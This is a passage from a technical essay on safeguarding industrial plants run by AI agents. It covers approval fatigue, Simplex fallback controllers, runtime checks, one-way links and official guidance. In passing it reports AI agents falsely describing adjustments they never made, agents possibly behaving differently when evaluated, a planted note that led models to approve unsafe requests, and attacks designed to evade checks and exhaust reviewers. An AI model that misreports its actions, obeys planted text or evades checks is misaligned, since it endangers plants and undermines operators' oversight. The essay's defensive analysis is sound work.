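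Real systems would fall between these cases. Operators share training and procedures, and older technology has shared faults too, for instance when one contractor misconfigures the same device at every site. Randomness in a language model's output and differences between tanks would also keep some of its errors from occurring at every site at once. But an average failure rate per site, the figure a vendor would most likely quote, doesn't show which case a real system is closer to.

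### What simulation can add

Agents have a clear advantage over human operators in that engineers can test them far more. An agent that makes a decision every ten minutes, as in Joo and Kim's experiment, makes 72 decisions in a 12-hour night. If each decision takes five seconds and the simulated tank adds no delay, the agent finishes a simulated night in six minutes. It would finish 3,000 different nights in 300 hours, or in three hours if engineers ran 100 copies at once. A human operator would need more than eight years to work that many nights.

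By the statistical standard applied earlier to the ENEOS column, 3,000 nights without a failure would rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 1,000 nights. The engineers could include burst mains, stuck sensors and large fires, which an operator might meet once in a career. *IndustriConnect* likewise evaluates agents on simulated equipment first.

The result applies only to nights like the simulated ones. Krans and Idzikowski note that mathematical models that work well in normal conditions can fail at physical extremes, where many of the worst accidents would happen. A simulator also contains only the dependencies its builders knew about, so it would probably have missed the one at Hatch. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated, a problem that does not arise when testing a valve.

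Simulation makes updates easier to manage. The 3,000 simulated nights would have to be rerun after every change to the model, but that takes only another three hours. It is harder to ensure that the vendor tells the plant about each change.

### Are agents only another controller?

The long record of the ENEOS controller supports an objection to much of the argument so far. Every controller turns inputs into outputs, and engineers have always protected plants by limiting the outputs. They don't need to understand a controller's reasoning to back it up with a float switch. On this view, an agent is just another controller, and the industry already knows how to limit what it can do.

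The objection is right about the worst outcome. If fixed limits hold the tank's set point between 550 and 750 mm, neither a language-model agent nor a learned controller can choose a value outside that range, so the most damage either can do at that tank is the same.

The history is less convincing about how often AI agents will make bad choices. The ENEOS controller's record covers a single column, so it provides little evidence about a general-purpose model that also reads maintenance notes and whose vendor may update it at any time.

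The objection depends mainly on owners keeping agents narrow. Engineers fix the range of a learned controller's outputs when they design it, but an agent's range can grow later. The factory agents of Köhle and colleagues work through OPC UA, a communication standard that lets other software call each of a machine's functions, and MCP can make these functions available to a language model. When an engineer adds a function to the machine's server, an agent connected this way may be able to use it without anyone retraining or reapproving the agent.

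Owners also have a reason to let this happen. A language model that may only choose a pump speed is slower than a learned controller and probably costs more to run. Companies want agents for problems that nobody foresaw, such as a conveyor that falsely reports success, and to solve those an agent needs text, tools and some freedom to choose what to do. So the objection holds for an agent that can only pick a few numbers within fixed limits, but not for most agents worth buying.

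### What easier attacks mean for the old defences

Tests in 2026 found that AI lowers the expertise needed to attack OT. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios and moved physical equipment within minutes in an isolated laboratory run by the consulting firm Booz Allen. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) describes a report which found that Claude could help plan attacks on controllers that water utilities use.

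In the best-documented real case, described in Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, an intruder got into the office network of a water utility serving Monterrey, Mexico, in January 2026. The intruder showed no meaningful knowledge of operational technology. AI models supplied some of that knowledge, but the attempt to enter the control system failed. When Dragos published the case, it had not seen attackers use AI to disrupt infrastructure autonomously.

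Lasting damage to plants has been rare partly because attackers knew little about the equipment, a protection that owners never controlled. It was probably strongest for unusual equipment, which few attackers had reason to study. *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) quotes Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security, who says that tailoring an attack to a single organisation takes "$3 and three minutes". This is a vendor's rough figure, but it is hard to dispute that the cost is falling. Wieczorek adds that defenders can now afford custom protection for a system of which only a dozen exist.

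Most of the deliberate defences become more valuable. *New report urges stronger OT security* (The IT Nerd, 2026) describes an industry coalition's report that cites CISA warnings about attackers using AI-generated scripts against industrial controllers. The weaknesses involved were familiar ones, such as outdated software and devices exposed to the Internet. Taking a controller off the Internet removes that route for beginners with an AI model as well as for experts.

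The same defences may also need to be stronger. If a plant faces 10 serious attempts a year and each has a 1% chance of success, it can expect one break-in every ten years. With 100 attempts a year, it can expect about one a year. Dragos concludes that firewalls, segmentation and strong passwords remain necessary, but that owners also need monitoring to detect attacks that get past them. Dragos sells such monitoring, though the arithmetic supports its advice. The float switch on the water tank remains as effective as before, because it has no network connection and never relied on attackers' ignorance.

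## Can a human operator be the main safeguard?

Plants have long relied on people to take over when automation fails, and official guidance on AI agents often calls for human involvement too. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why operators are a less reliable safeguard than they seem. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave operators with the rest. Those tasks are often rare and difficult, and operators get little practice at them.

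An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments. Someone out of practice tends to overshoot, and then can't easily tell whether the swings come from the fault or from their own corrections. Operators also need to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator summoned by an alarm doesn't have that time.

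Watching for trouble is difficult too. Experiments have found that even highly motivated people can pay attention for only about half an hour when very little is happening. The plant therefore needs automatic alarms, and somebody has to notice if those fail, which nobody did in Ohio in 2003. Good automation can also hide a fault. If the water tank springs a leak, the PLC speeds up the pump and the level stays at 650 mm, so the operator's screen looks normal until the pump can't go any faster.

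Bainbridge's most serious objection was that owners install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, and then ask the operator to check those decisions. She called this "an impossible task", which is too strong for obvious mistakes. An operator who couldn't work out the cheapest pumping schedule can still see that a set point of 1,100 mm would flood the tank. Her objection is more convincing for subtle mistakes, where finding the error takes nearly as much work as making the decision.

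### Milford Haven and the alarm targets

On 24 July 1994 an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. A control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a case summary from the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, also lists poor maintenance, a modification nobody had properly assessed, and screens that gave no overview of the process. Staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

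The number of alarms made it harder for the operators to respond. According to the figure usually quoted from the inquiry, two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. The accident supports Bainbridge's view that people struggle to take over during an emergency, although the main problems seem to have been overload and poor displays rather than lost skill.

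Industry guidance on alarms followed. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) first published its guide, EEMUA 191, in 1999, and the standard ISA-18.2 appeared in 2009, according to the equipment maker ABB. Both set a target of about one alarm every ten minutes per operator on average, and no more than about ten in any ten minutes when something goes wrong. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) explains that the average allows for the roughly ten minutes an operator needs to assess the situation, act, and see the process recover.

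Many plants were far from these targets when the Energy Institute published *Alarm handling* (2011).

| Measure | EEMUA recommendation | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Peak alarms in ten minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 |

The alarm rate at Milford Haven works out at 250 per ten minutes, which is within the range of peaks that these industries reported 17 years later. *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016), also from the Energy Institute, says that more than 100 alarms in ten minutes will probably make an operator abandon the alarm system.

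### Approving 720 proposals a shift

If an agent proposes one action a minute and an operator must approve each one, the operator makes 720 decisions in a 12-hour shift. At 30 seconds each, they take six hours, or half the shift. Under the 2016 guidance, operators should spend no more than a third of their time on alarms. If that limit also covered approvals, the operator would have at most four hours for them, with no time left for alarms.

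| Time to check one proposal | Hours of checking per shift | Operators needed at four hours each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 2 | 1 |
| 30 seconds | 6 | 2 |
| 2 minutes | 24 | 6 |
| 10 minutes | 120 | 30 |

Approving an agent's proposal should take an operator less time than handling an alarm, but the time saved comes from relying on the agent's diagnosis, which is part of what the operator is supposed to check. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

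Approving an agent's actions can even take more decisions than doing the job by hand. Before Yokkaichi had a learned controller, operators there adjusted the distillation column about 48 times in a 12-hour shift. An agent that sought approval every minute would require 15 times as many decisions.

The average also understates the workload at the busiest moments. If a disturbance leads the agent to make ten proposals in one minute, the operator needs five minutes to review them at 30 seconds each. By then, the readings that the last proposal was based on are several minutes old.

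### How well do people check AI agents?

The best evidence comes from coding agents, which have asked people for approval on a large scale. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* quotes an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe, so these rates don't prove that users are careless.

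Anthropic also reported an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An operator who received one proposal a minute would reach 50 within the first hour.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an operator whose mistake could flood a street. Anthropic also used the results to justify replacing most approvals with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The developer and blogger Simon Willison agrees that the automated check is better than constant approval, but points out that it misses 11%. That failure rate is slightly higher than the lowest safety integrity level allows.

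Adding the testers to the automated check would have raised the share of commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because they caught just six of the 116 commands the software missed. If the two checks had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16, so commands that got past the software were apparently more likely to get past the testers too.

The earlier calculation for a chemical vessel assumed that an operator fails to deal with 1 alarm in 10. If the operator failed as often as these testers did, the expected accident rate would rise from one every 20,000 years to about one every 2,300 years. Responding to an alarm is a different task from judging a request, so the second figure is probably too pessimistic. But the estimate depends heavily on the operator's assumed failure rate, which few plants have tested.

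Some approval requests give people little chance to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had approved actions automatically, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request was uninformative, for example showing a command without its effect on the files. A plant could avoid uninformative requests by having each one state the physical result, such as "raise tank 7 to 700 mm, 100 mm below the high alarm".

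People also miss errors when they have time to look. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people oversee a coding agent whose work sometimes contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't detect. The participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions. They found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

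A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants caught a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came right after a task that had visibly failed, but in 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but plant managers should be wary of expecting one frightening incident to keep operators alert for months.

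Participants who rated themselves advanced programmers resolved 57% of the hidden defects, while beginners resolved 17%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This fits Bainbridge's argument that supervisors need the skills of the job they supervise. Participants also spent longer on tasks where they resolved the defect, an average of 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 minutes where they missed it.

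Better displays may not fix this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a display that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Their 12 participants found errors faster with it, but they weren't meaningfully more accurate and were more confident when they missed an error. In an earlier test by the same team, a participant believed an agent's log that listed three items added to a shopping cart, although the browser showed only two. Operators would face the same problem with agents like those in Joo and Kim's experiment, which described adjustments they had never made. Operators should therefore check an agent's reports against the instruments.

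None of these studies tested control-room operators, who have more training and usually know their plant well. They may do considerably better, but no published study seems to have measured how often they catch an AI agent's mistakes.

### When there are only seconds to act

On a power grid, even a perfect reviewer can be too slow. The grid's frequency falls when demand exceeds generation, and if nothing responds, it begins to fall at a rate of:

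frequency × shortfall / (2 × *H*)

Here the shortfall is a fraction of the running generators' total capacity, and *H* is the number of seconds they could supply full output using only the energy stored in their spinning parts. If a 50-hertz grid with an *H* of 4 seconds suddenly loses 5% of its capacity, the frequency falls by 50 × 0.05 / 8, or about 0.3 hertz a second. If the grid starts disconnecting customers automatically at 49 hertz, it reaches that point in about three seconds. These inputs are illustrative, but under any similar assumptions, an operator who needs 30 seconds to approve a response would be far too late.

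Bainbridge concluded that failures which develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. She thought engineers shouldn't build the process if they can't provide one and the consequences of a failure would be unacceptable. Shutting down by hand is an option only when the process can be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is wrong.

The water tank usually gives an operator time to respond. If it is at 700 mm and rising by 10 mm a minute, the operator has half an hour before it reaches the critical level. Many grid decisions are slow as well, such as how much spare generation to keep running overnight. If an agent chose too little, the grid could fail when it lost a power station the next morning. A person could review that choice the evening before, but could not correct it in the three seconds after the station failed.

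### Approving actions, setting limits or standing by to stop

A person can approve each action, approve limits in advance, or supervise the agent and stop it if necessary. The evidence favours approving limits in advance for routine control and requiring individual approval only for a few serious actions.

| Arrangement | Staffing | Training | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Grows with the number of proposals | Enough knowledge of the process to judge every proposal | People stop checking carefully |
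| Approving limits in advance | Engineers' time at the start and after each change | Hazard analysis, including rare conditions | Bad choices within the limits |
| Supervising with power to stop | Somebody always available, often with little to do | Regular practice at running the process by hand | Fast failures, and processes with no safe way to stop |

Having operators approve every action soon becomes expensive. Suppose the water company's agent proposes one action every ten minutes at each of its 40 tanks, or 2,880 per 12-hour shift. At 30 seconds each, checking them takes 24 hours of work. If operators spend a third of their time on checking, the company needs six on duty. Covering each post around the clock takes more than four people, so the company would have to employ about 25.

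Individual approval is more practical when requests are rare. Reviewing five irreversible actions a shift, at ten minutes each, would take 50 minutes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that the major agent platforms are moving in this direction by flagging irreversible actions and letting people review plans or redirect an agent partway through a task. It also cites Google DeepMind work that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down, so a plant would need to cap the number of requests. Approving every action can also make sense for a limited period, as ENEOS did before letting the controller run the column directly.

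Approving limits in advance gives people time to think. For the tank, engineers would decide once how far and how fast the set point may move. People may examine this kind of proposal more carefully than individual requests, since Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its permission requests. The comparison is only suggestive, because users may reject a plan they dislike even if it isn't dangerous. Setting limits requires few people on shift, but it requires engineers who understand what happens during a large fire or a burst main and who review the limits whenever the plant or the model changes.

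As people gain experience with coding agents, they seem to shift from approving each action to supervising. New Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Resilient Cyber reports that this rises to over 40% with experience, while interruptions rise from about 5% of turns to 9%. Experienced users may be saving their attention for the moments that matter. But the figures don't show how many interruptions prevented harm, and some users may have interrupted because they changed their minds.

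*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that an agent's user has to pursue a goal and supervise the agent at the same time. An operator who also answers alarms and talks to maintenance crews would have the same difficulty. Given the half-hour limit on attention, a plant would need at least two people taking turns to watch an agent continuously. Otherwise, it would have to rely on alarms that don't depend on the agent.

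The value of a stop button also depends on how well the operator can run the plant afterwards, and few organisations in SANS's 2026 survey said they were fully able to do that for long. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process themselves for a short period in every shift. Half an hour in each 12-hour shift would give up about 4% of whatever the AI saves, which seems a small loss. Where this is impractical, operators need a simulator. A simple one can teach the basic behaviour of the process, but practising fast reactions requires an accurate, more expensive one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so the training also has to teach general ways of diagnosing problems.

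Training needs grow as automation improves, because operators who rarely have to step in get little practice. This is a problem for an owner who bought an agent to save on staff, and it may get worse with time. Bainbridge noted in 1983 that automated plants were relying on people who had learned their skills by running the process manually, and that later generations of operators couldn't be expected to have those skills.

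## Which safeguards carry over to AI agents, and how do they work?

Limits that engineers approve in advance protect a plant only if something enforces them on every command. A runtime check can do this without AI or a person. The idea dates back about thirty years and was meant for ordinary software controllers that were too complex for anyone to verify. An AI agent is an extreme case of such a controller.

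### What the check calculates

Take a larger tank than the one used so far, with a floor area of 50 square metres. The water stands at 3.0 m, and the limit is 4.0 m. An agent proposes an inflow of 0.10 cubic metres a second for ten minutes, with no outflow. The check predicts the result before any valve moves:

new level = level + (inflow − outflow) × time / area

This gives 3.0 + 0.10 × 600 / 50, or 4.2 m, so the check refuses the command.

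Most owners would want a margin below the limit. If engineers set the check to 3.8 m, the tank has room for another 40 cubic metres, and the largest acceptable inflow is 40 / 600, or about 0.067 cubic metres a second. The check could also trim the command to that figure instead of refusing it. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) describes filters that correct each command just enough to make it safe. Trimming keeps the plant running, but the agent has to receive the corrected figure, or it will plan its next step as if the tank had received the full inflow it requested.

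The calculation depends on the level sensor. If the sensor reads 0.5 m low, the water is actually at 3.5 m, and even the trimmed inflow takes it to 4.3 m. The water passes the limit after about six minutes, when the sensor shows only 3.5 m. Repeating the check every minute wouldn't help, because each check would use the same faulty sensor. The tank therefore still needs a separate high-level switch that stops the inflow regardless of the sensor's reading.

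### A simple controller behind a complex one

When a safeguard refuses a command, something still has to run the plant. In the Simplex architecture, a simple trusted controller takes over from the complex one. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi presented it in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (1995) as a way to upgrade control software safely while a plant was running. In one of their examples, researchers demonstrated a better process on a pilot plant, but the line manager wouldn't install it because the last change to the PLC program had stopped production and the technician who wrote the program had left. With Simplex, the factory could have tried the new software with the old version ready to take over.

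Sha and his co-authors sort a plant's conditions into operational states, mishap states (which cause damage or injury), and hazardous states in between. For the tank, levels up to 3.8 m could count as operational and levels above 4.0 m as mishaps. The safety margin is the shortest distance between operational and mishap states, here 0.2 m.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the parts of a run time assurance system. The primary controller does the normal work and may be impossible to verify fully, as with a neural network or a human pilot. A monitor watches for safety violations, and a backup controller always has a safe response ready. In an aircraft system that prevents crashes into the ground, that response is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre. Decision logic selects which controller's output reaches the equipment.

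The monitor has to act early enough for the backup to work. Suppose the tank's inlet valve takes two minutes to close and, as a cautious assumption, water enters at the full 0.10 cubic metres a second until it shuts. Another 12 cubic metres would raise the level by 0.24 m. The backup would have to take over by 3.76 m, so a monitor that acted only at 3.8 m would be too late.

Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* gives the general rule that the system rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts all others. Nobody has to establish that a command is good, which is useful when an agent's reasoning is hard to verify. Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight software is highly optimised, while its secondary controller builds on the control laws of the 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal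 software should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

According to Sha, engineers must verify three conditions for the simple part: that faults in the complex part can't corrupt it, that it runs on time, and that it works correctly despite every fault they have assumed. *S3A* (2012) addresses the first condition by putting the safety controller and decision logic on separate hardware. The plant then stays safe even if the complex controller is faulty, upgraded or infected with malware. An agent that runs on an engineering workstation and can rewrite the PLC's program would violate the first condition, even if that program were well written.

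Simplex traditionally also requires proof in advance that the backup is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace this proof. In one case study, groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions, even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands. Most plants probably don't need this refinement, because they already have a simple controller that has been in service for years.

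*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex for systems that learn, because testing them beforehand cannot guarantee that they will behave only as their designers anticipated.

### Language models that propose

In several systems published in 2026, a language model replaces the complex controller, and fixed rules or a simulation determine whether the system acts on its proposals. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods. Fixed rules can check whether a named valve exists and whether the plant may enter the proposed operating mode. They take almost no time to run, so the model can make many attempts. But they can't detect that a reactor will never reach a proposed temperature because its cooling valve is already fully open. A simulation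 can, but it takes longer, so it allows fewer attempts. If the model runs out of attempts, a conventional fallback takes over.

In *From Detection to Action* (2026), the same team, Vyas, Gill and colleagues, tested this design on simulations of a laboratory mixing rig and a chemical reactor. They gave two small language models, both well behind today's best, ten runs at each fault.

| Simulated plant | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
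|---|---|---|
| Mixing rig, five faults | 50 of 50 | 41 of 50 |
| Reactor, three faults | 28 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

The paper's totals for the mixing rig, 60 of 60 and 51 of 60, seem to include ten fault-free runs per model. A reactor run counted as a success only if the model's own proposal passed the check, without help from the fallback. Runs averaged about 30 to 55 seconds, which suits slow processes but rules out fast ones.

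After a check blocks a bad action, the agent still has to find one that works. When the reactor's cooling valve stuck nearly closed, GPT-4o-mini succeeded in only 4 of 10 runs, and none of the runs that needed a second attempt recovered. Vyas and his co-authors also point out that the simulator can test actions only against faults someone has already modelled.

Gopali and colleagues used a similar design in their water tank experiment. The five breaches their system prevented look less impressive given that it had forecast eight, while one of the conventional models prevented all four that it forecast. Each method was scored against its own forecasts, and the trials don't show what a real tank would have done. Their system also has no backup controller, so if every proposal fails the check, it only continues monitoring while the water rises.

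*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) tested a check on an agent's commands, using a model of a small power grid with 14 connection points. The agent could ask to change a generator's output, open a line, disconnect some customers or do nothing, and it had no credentials for the equipment. Before releasing a command, the check calculated the resulting power flows, usually in less than a millisecond. A program that chose actions at random stood in for the language model and made 421 unsafe proposals in 500 trials.

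A check that only verified the commands were well formed stopped none of the 421. A filter for suspicious text let 210 through, and the power-flow check stopped all 421. But Rafy used the same grid model to check the commands and to score the results, so the perfect score shows only that the software applied its rules correctly. When the lines could carry 20% less than the model assumed, the power-flow check approved 30% of unsafe commands. When the measured loads were off by up to 20%, it approved about 6%.

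These designs are hard to rank because each team chose its own plant, faults and definition of success. *ADMITBench* (2026) proposes a common format for judging whether a plant should accept a language model's advice. It has two example profiles so far, and nobody has used it to compare independent plants and vendors.

### When the check uses the agent's data

Some designs use a second AI agent to help check the first agent's actions. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) describes Grid-Agent, which has a validation agent, tries each action in a sandbox (an isolated test environment), and can undo the action before accepting it. A second agent can catch careless mistakes, but it adds little if both agents rely on the same false reading.

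Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, measured how much this matters for a check based on a physical model. The test used a simulated local grid with 26 solar installations. Each of 1,654 requests would let some of them export more power, which raises the voltage. Xia placed all the requests close to the voltage limit, where a check is most likely to make mistakes. When the data from the solar installations were false, a check that used the same data as the agent approved 95% of the unsafe requests.

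Xia's alternative takes readings from four customer meters that report through a separate channel and adds the predicted voltage rise to them. In the tank example, the equivalent is a second level gauge with its own wiring. If that gauge reads 3.5 m, the check adds the predicted 0.8 m, gets 4.3 m, and refuses the command.

The check then carries out part of the request and compares the result with its prediction. One minute of inflow at 0.067 should raise the tank level by 0.08 m. If the level rises by 0.10 m instead, the model has an error, perhaps in the recorded floor area. This trial step wouldn't reveal a gauge that always reads 0.5 m low, because the measured rise would still be correct. The check therefore needs the second gauge as well.

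| Check | Unsafe requests approved with false data | Safe requests refused with true data |
|---|---|---|
| Grid model using the agent's data, with a test for bad data | 95% | 3% |
| The same, with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
| The same, with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| Separate meters and a trial step | 3% | 22% |

A wider margin was a poor substitute for separate readings because it blocked at least half of the safe requests. But attacks designed around the check that used separate readings still got 20% of unsafe requests through, even after Xia corrected an input that still relied on the suspect data. The check also approved 12% of unsafe requests when the grid's records listed a solar installation on the wrong phase. The meters' locations came from the same records, so the meters were not fully independent.

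Xia also had three Claude models decide on such requests, with the separate meters among their tools. The agents consulted the meters in 89% to 100% of episodes without being told to. None of the 174 unsafe requests with false data ended in a violation. But when the data included a planted note that verification was unnecessary, two of the models approved a total of three unsafe requests. An enforced check outside the agent would have stopped all three.

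In a later test, the agents could call the check themselves, and they did so in at least 93% of episodes. Requiring them to use it didn't reduce violations, because the check had missed nearly all the remaining ones. For models this careful, improving the check seems more valuable than requiring its use. But an owner can't be sure that the next model will be as careful, and the requirement lowered the share of safely releasable power that the agents released by only 2 to 5 percentage points.

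### Unsafe sequences and processes that can't stop

Commands that are safe individually can be unsafe together. Suppose two agents each propose an inflow of 0.05 cubic metres a second for ten minutes. Either inflow alone would raise the water in the tank from 3.0 to 3.6 m. If the check tests both against the current level, it approves both, and the water reaches 4.2 m. The check therefore has to count approved water that hasn't yet arrived.

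*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) addresses this by giving each component a contract. The contracts together imply that the whole system is safe. The tank's owner could, for example, allow each agent to raise the level by at most 0.4 m.

Sequences of commands are harder to check. An agent might fill the tank to 3.8 m and later close the outlet for maintenance. Each step is safe when it happens, but together they leave a nearly full tank that can't drain if a storm sends in more water. A check would catch this only if its model included the storm. Rafy tested single commands and left sequences to future work.

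Refusing a command can also be unsafe. When Rafy's check refuses a command, the system does nothing and alerts an operator or a separate controller. Du and Chan assume that if a language model fails to answer, its last target stays in force. Both responses work only if the process can safely stay as it is. In the reactor that Vyas and his co-authors simulated, deposits gradually reduced the cooling until the temperature rose even with the cooling valve fully open. Doing nothing would have let the reactor overheat, and the solution was to reduce the feed.

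A process that can't quickly reach a safe state needs a backup that can keep it running, as the 777's secondary controller keeps the aircraft flying. A heating plant in winter, for example, could fall back on conventional control at reduced output. Engineers have to build and test the backup before giving an agent write access. If they can't, the agent should probably only recommend actions.

### Tools and one-way links

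Segmentation limits which machines can communicate, and the closest equivalent for an agent is a short, closed list of tools. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026), the model may only suggest which lines to open during shutoffs meant to prevent wildfires. It writes its suggestions in a format that existing grid software can check.

In *Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems*, Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues (2026) let language models propose combinations of security measures for network gateways from a list of ten, and fixed logic made the final choice. The system never activated conflicting measures in runs of 500 and 1,000 decisions. The measures were software settings, so a mistake would have been easier to reverse than a physical accident such as an overflow.

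Limiting an agent to a closed list of commands rules out whole categories of mistakes, as long as the agent doesn't automatically gain every new function a machine offers. But all 421 unsafe commands in Rafy's test were on the list, so an agent limited this way still needs a runtime check.

One-way data transfer works well for agents that only read data. Hardware that can send data in only one direction copies the plant's readings to an outside network, where the agent analyses them. Nothing the agent writes can travel back over that link, even if planted text has misled it. Its recommendations can then affect the equipment only if a person acts on them.

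An agent with write access can't work through a link that only sends data out, because its commands have to travel into the plant. The owner can keep the outgoing link one-way and add a narrow incoming path, such as one that carries a single set point to the runtime check. The equipment then depends on the check for protection instead of the one-way hardware.

### Identities and updates

Least privilege means giving each user only the permissions its job requires. For agents, it also means giving each one its own identity. If the agents for 40 tanks share an account, the log can't show which one sent a bad command, and the owner can't block one without blocking them all. With most older controllers, a gateway has to check these identities.

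Xia's system goes further by issuing a token with each approval, and the token is valid only for the exact settings approved. For the tank, approval for an inflow of 0.067 wouldn't cover 0.10. Separate identities don't solve the confused deputy problem, because the planted note in Xia's test worked on agents that were entitled to approve requests.

Simplex was originally designed for change control. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi noted that critical systems often run copies of the same software and follow the majority. Upgrading a minority of the copies has no effect, but if a majority is upgraded and the new version has a fault, the system fails. Simplex avoids this by running the new version while keeping a trusted one ready to take over.

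The tutorial by Vyas and colleagues recommends fixing the language model's version and recording it with every decision. At each update, engineers should replay recorded faults and judge the new version by whether its proposals pass the check, not by how closely its wording matches the old version's.

Their experiments show why these tests are necessary. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini come from the same company and use the same interface, but when the cooling valve was stuck, one recovered the reactor in all ten runs and the other in only four. Replacing one with the other could make a plant much less safe without causing a visible software error.

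A new prompt may need testing too. When Xia added safety rules to the prompt, violations caused by wrong grid records fell from four to one for one model and rose from one to four for another. The test included only 23 unsafe requests of this kind, so both changes could be due to chance, but the rules didn't guarantee an improvement.

An owner can avoid a vendor's unannounced updates by running a model on its own computers, but that model will usually be less capable than a vendor-hosted one that costs the same.

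### Protection outside the agent's reach

Independent safety systems need the least adaptation because they don't depend on what kind of controller is in charge. But as the earlier calculation for a chemical vessel showed, a common cause of failure can remove most of their benefit, and an agent could become one. If the same agent runs the tank, schedules tests of the high-level switch and writes the maintenance reports, one mistake could overfill the tank and hide that the switch no longer works.

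A runtime check is not reliable enough to replace that switch. Xia's improved check missed about 1 in 32 unsafe requests with false data, and 1 in 5 when the attacks were designed to evade it. A miss rate of 1 in 5 is worse than the lowest safety integrity level allows. The comparison is rough because Xia chose difficult requests, but few owners would rely on the check alone.

Conventional control also carries over well, and both Google and ENEOS kept it available as a backup to their learned controllers. In the table, "fully" means that a safeguard can protect equipment from an agent as well as it did from earlier controllers, if the owner meets the condition in the last column.

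| Safeguard | Form it takes for an agent | Carries over? | Condition or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | A short, closed list of tools | Partly | A permitted tool can still do harm |
| One-way data transfer, for an agent that only reads | A copy of the plant's data outside the plant | Fully | People must judge the agent's advice before acting on it |
| One-way data transfer, for an agent with write access | None | Not | Commands have to travel inwards |
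| Least privilege | A separate identity and few permissions for each agent | Partly | A misled agent still has a valid identity |
| Change control | Fixed model versions and replayed fault tests | Partly | Vendors may change models, and tests cover only known faults |
| Limits on commands | A runtime check on every proposal | Partly | The check needs a sound model and true readings |
| Return to conventional control | A simple controller that takes over, as in Simplex | Fully | It must be able to keep the process safe and take over in time |
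| Independent safety system | The same switch or shutdown system as before | Fully | The agent must have no way to alter it |

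## What do rules and official guidance now ask of AI with control authority?

In most places, no law written for AI would prevent an owner from putting an AI agent in charge of pumps without a runtime check or a fallback controller. The most specific official documents on AI in operational technology (OT) are voluntary. The binding rules mostly cover AI with a safety function or any computer that matters to the power grid, and the main European ones don't apply until December 2027.

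### The December 2025 principles

Nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* on 3 December 2025. The agencies ask owners to understand AI's risks, consider whether a site needs it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely. Their firmest statement about control, in a table of risks, is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. They warn that AI may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and can invent plausible but false information.

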